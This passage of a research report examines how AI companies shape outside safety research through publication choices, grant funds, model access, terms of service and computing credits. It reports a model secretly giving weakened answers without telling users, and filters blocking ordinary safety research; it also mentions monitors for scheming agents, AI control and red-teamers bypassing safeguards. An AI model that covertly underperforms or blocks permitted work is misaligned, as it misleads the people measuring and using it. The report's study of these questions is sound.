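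Research on everyday harms grew alongside safety research, at least at the ten conferences that Silva studied. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from safety research.

The safety papers rarely deal with people. About 94% relied on automated measurements, and only about 1% studied human participants. Harm to people or social groups came up in 11% of the safety abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Some of this gap follows from Silva's definitions, which put discrimination and privacy under ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly found in their own collection that ethics researchers had long studied injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate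 risks from what AI might become able to do.

### Why companies choose these topics

Commercial usefulness explains much of what companies study. It fits their many papers on human feedback and the high share of their papers on factual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that companies study explainability partly because it helps them satisfy regulators and sell products.

The idea that companies study responsible AI mainly to improve their products explains patent citations less well. If it were right, the companies' inventions should draw on this research. Ahmed and colleagues found that American patents cited 7,532 of the companies' papers on conventional AI but only 88 on responsible AI. The gap partly reflects how few responsible AI papers companies write, and a company can use research without patenting anything. IBM, for example, released a free set of tools for detecting unfair decisions.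 Still, the low number fits better with research done for reputation or regulation, or because the staff care about it.

Inside access is consistent with companies' work on training and testing, because their researchers can change a model during training and examine it before release. It does not explain why companies published on behaviour at about the same rate as universities, even though companies had records of everyday use and universities had almost none. Strauss and colleagues think that companies avoid publishing this research because detailed records could be used against them in lawsuits. That would explain the similar rates, but a count of papers can't show motive.

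Strauss and colleagues also blame the field's inherited concern with catastrophe, which they call "x-risk" ideology. They trace both alignment and evaluation research to it, and say it spread from companies to academic centres at Berkeley and Stanford. This concern probably helps explain why the labs have safety teams, and why those teams look for danger in the model rather than in how a company sells it.

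But the work most directly tied to concern about catastrophe is rare in both of the more detailed counts. Power-seeking, control and model organisms together accounted for four of Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers. At the conferences Silva studied, control, deception, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risks together accounted for 28 of 2,182 papers. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks may work on interpretability or human feedback as a step towards preventing them, but those topics also attract people without that concern.

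### Research that companies do not publish

All these counts cover only the research that companies chose to publish. Suppose a company completes 50 studies of training methods and 50 of harm to users, then publishes 40 of the first and 10 of the second. Training would account for 80% of its published studies but only half of its completed ones.

Companies can have reasons to withhold safety research other than hiding harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing robustness research can help attackers, while publishing honesty research could help competitors make more reliable products. Companies may therefore do more work on both topics than is apparent from their published papers. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish and also impresses technical job applicants.

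Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of tighter limits on publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publication harder in order to protect its lead. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the changes included stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

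A six-month delay would mainly affect when papers appear. It could still distort a comparison like Strauss and colleagues', which ended in March 2025 and would have missed any embargoed papers from the previous six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious allegation, that the company held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

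The report covered AI research in general and does not establish how many safety papers the company withheld. But red-teaming studies expose a model's weaknesses, so such a policy could easily affect them. Withholding research on OpenAI's models would also give less reason to hope that rival companies will expose one another's flaws. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* worried that much of the evidence on AI comes from companies with a commercial interest in making their models look extremely robust.

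*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that employees at DeepMind's London laboratories were increasingly frustrated with legally binding restrictions on what they could say. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was losing researchers to competitors and that the losses had coincided with the tighter publication rules. A quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules drove people away, because pay and many other things could also explain the moves.

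### Whether universities followed the companies

A difference between company and university topics does not show that companies changed what anyone else studied. If companies had steered university research toward their own topics, the difference would have shrunk, so a wide gap could mean that universities resisted their influence. If the topics are similar, universities could have adopted the companies' topics, or both groups could have been responding to the same new models.

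The order in which companies and academics take up a topic is more informative. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that academics are "tailing" industry, but they did not measure who moved first. Ahmed and colleagues did, and found that, at least up to 2022, companies tended to publish on certain responsible AI topics after academics had introduced them. That result may not apply to red-teaming or alignment training, where companies had the newest models.

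Silva argues that companies set the agenda through their safety frameworks, which are published policies listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards. Most of these policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and few cover discrimination. Silva expects these policies to determine which tests researchers build and which projects win funding. Few of the conference papers are about dangerous abilities, biological risks or control, so they give this argument little support. Companies may still have shaped the agenda of academic conferences in other ways.

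Companies may have influenced the safety research agenda through their products. Red-teaming and alignment training made up 38% of the conference safety papers, and over the period researchers moved from trying to understand models towards attacking and restraining language models. Chatbot companies need to solve these problems, and anyone with a chatbot can study them cheaply, so either could explain the shift. The number of safety papers rose most sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, which fits both explanations. Silva did not record researchers' employers or funding, so the data can't show whether those with company ties changed direction before the others did.

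## What company-funded safety grants have paid for

Companies that fund outside safety research usually name the topics before anyone applies, so lists of grants are more direct evidence of what companies want from the field than counts of papers. AI companies have paid into two large pooled funds for outside research. One has mostly funded tests of AI models, while the other has supported a good deal of theory.

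### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, for researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. They announced it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded a few months earlier. Two charitable foundations also contributed, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum announced only the combined sum, so the companies' share is unclear.

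The companies chose the fund's research focus before it issued its first call for proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money would mainly support new evaluations and red-teaming methods for potentially dangerous abilities. Earlier that year the companies had promised the White House they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

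The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers advised it. Like the scientists who reviewed the tobacco industry's indoor-air projects, Meridian's reviewers could judge each proposal on its merits, but only within a subject the companies had picked.

For its first round of grants, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself rather than holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grants were meant to fund new methods for evaluating models, including red-teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already released.

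Twelve recipients shared $4 million in grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) groups their work under three themes: evaluations of biological risks, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour. Judging by the round's stated purpose, all 12 grants are for evaluation research in a broad sense. The deception work is the hardest to classify because researchers can look for deception in a model's answers or in its internal workings, and the second approach would be interpretability research.

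Two projects completed in early 2025 fit the pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a 322-question test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Many questions include photographs or microscope images. The research firm Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. Companies need tests like these for their own safety policies, so the fund saved them some work. But regulators and academics can use the virology test too, and a high score could embarrass the company that made the model.

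SecureBio and Nemesys both received money again in the second round. Two repeat grants are weak evidence that the funder favoured researchers whose results it had liked, as the sponsor did in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation. Any sensible funder would return to people who had finished their work.

### The calls for proposals

The AI Safety Fund held open competitions for its second round, publishing three requests for proposals (RFPs) in November and December 2024. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000. Its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had a limit of $500,000.

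| Call | Suggested tests and measurements | Other suggested work |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | AI's ability to carry out attacks; how much AI helps human attackers and defenders; phishing and other manipulation | Forecasts of AI's effect on cybersecurity |
| Biosecurity | Hiding work on weapons; use of biological design software; help with harmful research; obtaining dangerous viruses | Removing dangerous knowledge from models; safeguards that users cannot strip out |
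| AI agents | Unexpected behaviour | Identity systems for agents; tracking changes to agents in use; oversight of agents; marking AI-generated media |

Eight of the 15 suggestions are for tests or measurements. Applicants could propose other topics within each field, but the fund wanted technical research, and none of the calls listed interpretability or the study of laws and institutions. Under the heading "agent governance infrastructure", the agent call lists technical work on cryptographic identities for AI agents and ways to detect tampering.

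The conditions narrowed the choice further. Each project had to last a year or less and apply directly to the most advanced models. Reviewers also scored proposals on how practical their results would be. A mathematician working on idealised agents would have struggled to meet these conditions, as would a psychologist who wanted to follow teenagers' use of a companion chatbot for three years.

The fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing those funders would not disqualify them. That protects a researcher who wants to show that a company's model is dangerous, but it doesn't help one whose question falls outside the fund's calls for proposals.

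Applications closed in January 2025. That June, Meridian, the outside organisation that controlled the fund, announced that it was closing down, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over. By then the Forum's board had representatives from Amazon and Meta as well as the four founding companies, and most board members worked in policy or public affairs.

The change of manager can't explain the second round's topics, because Meridian had already published the calls. It could have affected which applicants won, since the awards came only at the end of 2025. It will matter more for any money still to be awarded. The Forum puts the fund at $12 million and the two rounds at $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles.

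### The 11 grants of December 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, which shared more than $5 million. Their titles give a fair idea of what each recipient proposed to do:

| Recipient | Project | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Evaluating whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Evaluation |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Evaluation |
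| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Evaluation |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people | Evaluation |
| Morgan State University | Comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Evaluation |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Red-teaming |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Probably evaluation |
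| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Monitoring |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect a type of biological threat | Biological defence |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Oversight |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents | Multi-agent behaviour, closest to governance |

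Seven of the 11 projects concern evaluation, benchmarks or red-teaming. Five titles use some form of the words "evaluation" or "benchmark", and Faculty AI's refers to red-teaming. FAR.AI's is less clear, but its project aims to quantify a gap, which requires measurement. The count might be six under a stricter definition, or eight if Apollo's monitors are treated as an ongoing test of behaviour.

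None of the projects appears, from its title, to be about interpretability. Apollo's comes closest because it concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, and signs of this might be visible inside the model. But the title specifies "black box" monitors, which assess a system's behavior without looking inside it.

The Toronto project comes closest to governance. Its researchers study how sanctions work among AI agents, which could help in designing rules for settings such as automated markets. Most governance researchers, however, study rules that bind companies and governments rather than software.

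These grants support part of the critics' case, because a fund started by AI companies spent most of its money on tests and, judging by the titles, none on law or everyday harms. The grants don't support the suspicion that companies use them to draw outsiders into interpretability. The fund's conditions may have discouraged interpretability work, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of most of the leading models that companies have released.

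Two of the 11 grants went to research on groups of AI agents. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect that subject because no single company has much to gain from it. A pooled fund may avoid this problem because the companies share the cost.

The fund chose these projects from more than 100 proposals, but the list of winners doesn't show whether the reviewers favoured tests. If two-thirds of the applicants had also proposed tests, the reviewers would have shown no preference for them, and the emphasis on tests would have come entirely from the calls for proposals. If only a third had, the reviewers would have favoured tests strongly.

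Funders outside the industry also wanted tests at the time. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023, a month after the companies launched the AI Safety Fund. It later asked for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. AI companies were therefore not the only funders interested in testing, and the fund's philanthropic backers might have chosen the same subject without them.

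The Forum has also paid for research outside the fund. In June 2025 it announced a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with help from a leading AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. The study could produce evidence that AI companies would find very unwelcome, but like most of the fund's grants, it concerns what a model enables a dangerous person to do.

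### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has backed a much wider range of research. Its first round provided more than £27 million for over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The total is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, roughly four times what the AI Safety Fund awarded across both its rounds.

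OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) was about a fifth of the total, enough to pay for 12 average projects, and more than the AI Safety Fund's whole second round. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with charities, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The four companies' combined share is therefore at least a fifth, and could be larger depending on how much the other three contributed.

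The institute selects the winning proposals. OpenAI joined after experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, so its money could increase the number of winners but could hardly have changed what people had applied to study. This argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which were backers before the institute announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. A company that can see the proposals before it pays can also choose to support a fund whose direction it already likes, without interfering in the selection.

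The UK AI Security Institute appointed outside experts to guide the research. It lists seven, including a cognitive scientist, two theoretical computer scientists, the head of Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models), and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind whose place in the group was still to be confirmed. The two theorists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, recommend the project because it seeks mathematical guarantees that a system will behave as intended.

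Such guarantees differ greatly from benchmark tests. OpenAI lists the project's subjects as computational complexity theory, game theory, economic theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography. A complexity theorist, who studies how much computing a problem requires, might ask whether a weak but honest checker can verify the work of a much more powerful system without redoing it. An economist might ask what rewards would make it pointless for that system to lie.

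Some of the money went outside universities. In *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, Griffin (2026) mentions a grant for the "Scientist AI" of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. Advisers guide the fund's direction rather than score applications, so his role may not have affected the award. Still, it shows that conflicts of interest arise in a small field even when no company is involved.

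OpenAI says it contributed partly because it favours a division of labour in which outsiders test different assumptions and pursue conceptual ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It also describes this research as insurance, because the field will need people who have been working on other approaches if today's methods stop working as models become more capable, or if a breakthrough changes the nature of the problem.

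The insurance argument is good regardless of OpenAI's motives. If every group relies on the same method, one flaw in it could make them all fail. A fund that wants to avoid this should support some work that most experts think is unlikely to succeed.

OpenAI has funded both theoretical work on cheating in abstract games and, through the AI Safety Fund, outside testing of released models for dangerous abilities. A suspicious reader could argue that the theory grants protect sales by keeping theorists busy with work that doesn't involve examining ChatGPT, but the testing grants count against that explanation. A critic who dismissed each kind of work as a distraction from the other would object to any grant a company made. To show that the funding steers research, the critic would need to identify a topic that both kinds of grant leave out.

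Neither fund lists the regulation of AI companies or the everyday effects of their products among its main subjects. Companies pay for research on policy and economics through separate programmes, which may explain why the funds leave out regulation. This explanation works less well for the harmful everyday effects, because a study of how chatbots affect their users would easily count as safety research.

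Public funders also spend much less on AI's effects on society than on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute has a separate programme on the social systems and infrastructure where organisations are introducing AI. It made 20 grants of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total, compared with £27 million for the Alignment Project. The 20 were seed grants, and the £27 million includes other backers' money, but the gap still suggests that officials, like companies, gave priority to making AI systems behave as intended.

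Support for theory on this scale may not last. Griffin reported in March 2026 that a second round would open that summer. But the institute says on its page that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Grants from single companies

A company acting alone can choose its topics more freely. In December 2023 OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme, with support from Eric Schmidt, for research on superalignment, its term for controlling AI systems more capable than people. The suggested topics included interpretability and ways for people to supervise such systems, which OpenAI's own superalignment team was also studying. The programme thus extended a company's research agenda into universities more openly than the AI Safety Fund did, and it offered money for interpretability research, which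 the fund's calls did not. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

The newest programme pays in computing credits. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining AI models. It made the offer in August 2026, soon after releasing two models that anyone can download and modify. Most of its suggested projects concern the risks of such models:

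- whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones
- how to find dangerous material in training data without discarding useful science
- whether safeguards survive when someone retrains the model
- why training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general
- when models learn to score well without doing the task
- how much harm a determined attacker could do with a released model.

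Several of these could produce bad news for the company. For example, if safeguards never survive retraining, releasing models in this way is harder to defend, and the company says even proof of such limits would be useful. The credits influence the choice of method more than the conclusion, because they are valuable to researchers who retrain models and almost worthless to theorists, lawyers or sociologists.

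The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made "AI Resilience" one of its three initial priorities, alongside medical research and support for civil society. It says the programme supports "practical technical solutions" that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That would suit people who build tests or defences better than people who study laws, but the one-line description is too brief to show how the foundation will spend the money. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the foundation's board.

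### Whether papers follow grants

If grants steered the field, research on a topic should have grown after it received funding. A public dataset compiled in 2026 allows a rough check. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations. The compiler also searched online preprints for words associated with each topic and counted the results by year.

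The recorded grants total about $764 million. Charities and individual donors account for 54% of this and governments for 44%. The only company entry is the AI Safety Fund's $9.2 million, which is 1% of the total and includes money from philanthropists. Adding OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project and its whole superalignment programme would raise the company share to between 3% and 4%. Some government sums are budgets rather than completed grants, but even among non-government grants the AI Safety Fund accounts for only about 2%.

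Company grants make up so small a share of funding that they are unlikely to have steered the whole field by themselves. They could have mattered more in a single area, such as evaluation. The dataset has no grants specifically for evaluation before 2024 and about $97 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. The AI Safety Fund supplied less than a tenth of that. Most was public money from new government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, though those governments may have taken some of their ideas from companies.

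Other topics grew without much recorded grant money, or received the money without producing many papers:

| Topic | Recorded grants | Matching preprints | Comparison with the field's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1 million | 69 in 2021, 657 in 2025 | Far more papers than the money predicts |
| Human feedback and related training | None | 25 in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | Growth without recorded grants |
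| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer than the money predicts | Money ahead of papers |
| Agent foundations | Some, mostly from charities | Very few before 2024 | Money ahead of papers |

The comparison in the last column uses a simple ratio:

papers relative to money = a topic's papers ÷ (the topic's grants × the field's average number of papers per dollar)

A ratio of 1 means that a topic has as many papers as expected from its grants. For interpretability the ratio is about 37. If these figures are right, interpretability researchers either needed very little money per paper or had other funding.

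Human feedback is the clearest example of a topic that produced papers without grants. Companies had a commercial reason to develop the method even without grants, and it soon became a standard part of building a language model. Much of the later research probably concerns products more than safety. A topic can therefore spread because it is useful to industry, even if no company pays outsiders to study it.

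Governance looks like the opposite case partly because of how the compiler counted papers. Technical researchers usually post preprints, while many lawyers and policy researchers publish in law journals or in reports from their own institutes. A large grant to a policy institute could therefore produce many reports that the search would miss. The figures do show that outside donors were willing to pay for governance research, whatever companies preferred. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

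The compiler argues that donors stopped finding abstract theory such as agent foundations convincing once language models made experiments possible. This fits the tractability explanation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to give up its technical research. But the compiler offers such explanations as interpretation, and the numbers don't clearly support this one. Agent foundations has more grant money per paper than the field's average, and the paper count is unreliable because the term is recent and older work on the same problems often doesn't use it. The Alignment Project's support for complexity and game theory suggests that some donors are still interested in theory, though perhaps of a different kind.

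In at least one area, AI control, the money came first. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, before papers on the topic became common, and Redwood had set out its agenda for this work by 2023. This suggests that a donor can help create a research topic by funding a group before it has chosen its agenda. The dataset labels the early grants as money for AI control even though Redwood had not yet settled on that agenda, so it understates funding for any other subjects the group spent the money on.

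A sudden loss of funding is a better test of whether research depends on grants than a gradual rise. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a charitable fund that had promised about $160 million and paid out nearly $19 million in named grants for AI safety. The number of safety preprints, counting each paper once, still rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. The effect of the collapse can't be separated from that of ChatGPT, which appeared in the same month and drew a great many researchers to language models, so the rise doesn't establish that papers depend little on grants.

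The dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own research, which is its most serious omission for a study of company influence. Suppose an AI company employs 20 interpretability researchers, each costing $500,000 a year in pay and computing. It would spend $10 million a year, about ten times all the interpretability grants in the dataset, and none of it would appear there. This missing money may account for most of the 37-fold gap. The grant totals also exclude investment in startups, such as the $50 million raised by the interpretability company Goodfire. The compiler lists investors separately because they expect a return.

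Money also flows between charities and companies, which makes it harder to label funding as philanthropic or corporate. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave most of its technical AI safety funding for the year, $30 million, to OpenAI. On a list of donors, that sum would appear as philanthropy, although an AI company decided how to use it.

Grant totals don't include the research tools that companies release for free. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of tools for examining the internal workings of its open models. Building such tools takes far more computing power than most university groups have, but a doctoral student can use them to write an interpretability paper without a grant.

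## Dependence on companies for model access, computing power and jobs

A company can influence outside research without awarding a grant, because researchers may need its permission to examine a model, its computing credits to run experiments, or a job there when a university contract ends. Grant lists don't include these forms of dependence, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews, terms of service and researchers' accounts of projects they could not do.

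### What each level of access permits

Most people use a language model through an app. Researchers usually prefer an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send thousands of prompts and record the answers. Either way, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the researcher retrain it. Grey-box access reveals some of this information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

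Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divided access more finely and asked which research needs each kind. The table follows their categories and adds usage logs:

| Access | What the researcher can do | Examples of safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | Send prompts and read answers | Will the model help with a cyberattack? Which wordings get past its safeguards? |
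| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | How close did the model come to a dangerous answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Do safeguards survive retraining? |
| Activations | Read and change the values the model computes as it answers | Are there internal signs of deception when an answer looks honest? |
| Weights | Download the numbers that make up the model and alter them | Which parts of the model produce a behaviour? |
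| Training data and snapshots | See what the model learnt from and how it changed | Did the model copy a bad habit or develop it without examples? |
| Usage logs | See how people use the product over time | Do some users become dependent on it? |

A researcher can have a complete copy of a model and still not know how its developer trained it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, the researcher learnt that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant.

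Companies have good reasons to restrict some of this access. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to competitors, and that someone who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. They think companies could manage most of these risks with secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

### How access affects the choice of topic

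Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. They started with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added others that cited them. Industry researchers wrote 37, and in 26 of those they studied only models built by their own organisation. University researchers wrote 18, of which ten used only models that anyone could download and five used only models accessed through an API.

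| Models studied | Alignment papers | Evaluation papers | Interpretability papers | Robustness papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own models | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Downloadable models only | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| API only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| More than one kind of access | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Five of the six API-only papers were evaluations, and none concerned alignment or interpretability. This fits the suspicion that limited access pushes outsiders towards testing finished models, but six papers is a very small sample. Researchers could also do interpretability work on downloadable models, and nine interpretability papers used only those.

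The interviews are more direct evidence that access changes which questions people study. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers, and seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes models, which requires a practical way to fine-tune them. These researchers described dropping questions they wanted to study, which a count of published papers would not show, though seven people are too few to establish how common this is across the field.

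Limited access hinders research on users most, because even white-box access to a model reveals nothing about them. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have the logs of users' conversations and the internal reports of safety incidents. Prompting a model through an API is a poor substitute, because the API may lack many of the safeguards and extra instructions that a company builds into its app. It also wouldn't show, for example, whether lonely people talk to the app every night.

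Companies publish some research on these logs, but they decide what it covers. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people who used Claude through the company's app but not businesses that used it through the API.

Outsiders could collect some of this evidence themselves. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends crowdsourcing data, including data on how people use the models. Volunteers may differ from other users, and recruiting them takes time and money. Still, a psychologist can survey teenagers for a year without a company's permission, so lack of access does not fully explain why so few researchers study everyday harms.

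### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it, read its activations and remove parts of it to see what changes. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or update it during an experiment. Researchers can therefore do interpretability work, and build deliberately misaligned models to study, without a company's approval for each project.

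In 2023 the main drawback of open models was that they weren't good enough. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to know how a model keeps track of names such as x and y after a user says what they stand for. The largest commercial models did this easily, but open models struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism. The best open models now trail the leading closed ones by months, and researchers can use open models to study many abilities that once existed only in commercial systems.

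Even with open weights, outsiders still cannot see how people use a commercial product, or know whether a result from an open model also holds for a closed one. Few developers release their training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo family of models, along with snapshots from different stages of training. Outsiders can use these to study how a behaviour develops, but only in models less capable than the leading ones.

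The most capable models may also reach outsiders late. The forum post *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the companies. Commenters recalled that in 2023 outside researchers could get an early version of GPT-4 by messaging OpenAI. One commenter said that access to unreleased models had since become much harder to get and might now need the government's approval as well as the company's.

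### Terms of service and account bans

A company's terms of service can discourage research even on models that anyone can use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies banned much of what red-teamers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

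Researchers who fear losing their accounts may choose safer questions. Longpre and colleagues say that some might test mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. They also describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. Both points come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone whom company rules had deterred from doing safety research at all, so the conversations could understate the problem.

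One proposal is for companies to make two commitments to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, though they could still face criminal charges. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, so that companies could not reserve access for people they liked.

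OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of this protection was still unclear. In 2025 Longpre and others called on companies to accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only security holes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a form that can send one report to many companies and public databases (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design.

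To design the form, its developers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors. Three of the four company systems accepted only vulnerabilities, a term from computer security. A report that a chatbot slowly made users dependent would fit better in one of the independent databases, several of which accepted any kind of hazard. The form makes reporting easier but gives no legal protection, and its developers say that safe harbours "remain essential".

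In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on helping people develop advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. A researcher measuring the model's abilities could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best it could produce. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company would instead openly pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

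Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But safety researchers also account for a tiny share of traffic, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the limits would affect them. The limits targeted tasks such as building systems to train large models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between these tasks and technical safety research is blurry.

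*Model access for third-parties* contains conflicting evidence on how much safeguards hinder safety research. Its author had not seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals, but in the comments, one researcher said that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue" for work on AI control, and another said that Fable often blocked ordinary research on strategy. These complaints mostly concern filters meant to stop misuse, so they don't suggest that the company was trying to suppress safety research, even though the filters blocked some research.

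In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards. Such a programme would help the people it admitted, but it would also give the company more say over who can do research.

### Computing credits

Even research through an API can be expensive. A student who asks five models 2,000 questions, ten times each, makes 100,000 requests, which cost $3,000 at three cents each. Companies often help with credits, but the student can spend them only on the company's own products, as with Thinking Machines' credits for retraining models.

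*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten current programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Companies run six of them. Universities run two others and can choose the winners, but companies still supply what is awarded: credits for Claude at the University of Toronto and for Google's cloud at Stanford. Public programmes do not fully avoid this dependence either, since AI companies also provide credits through the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource.

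Six of the ten programmes did not specify how long access would last. This matters more for a doctorate than for a two-week test, because a student who spends a year building software around one company's model may have to start again if the credits run out or the company withdraws the model. Credits therefore favour short projects that send prompts to existing products. This effect on the agenda is an inference from what the credits can buy, since Lavinda did not study whether recipients changed topic.

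Universities can also delay access to AI tools. Lavinda won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team and asked the university whether students could use it. Eighteen days later, the only reply was an automatically generated ticket.

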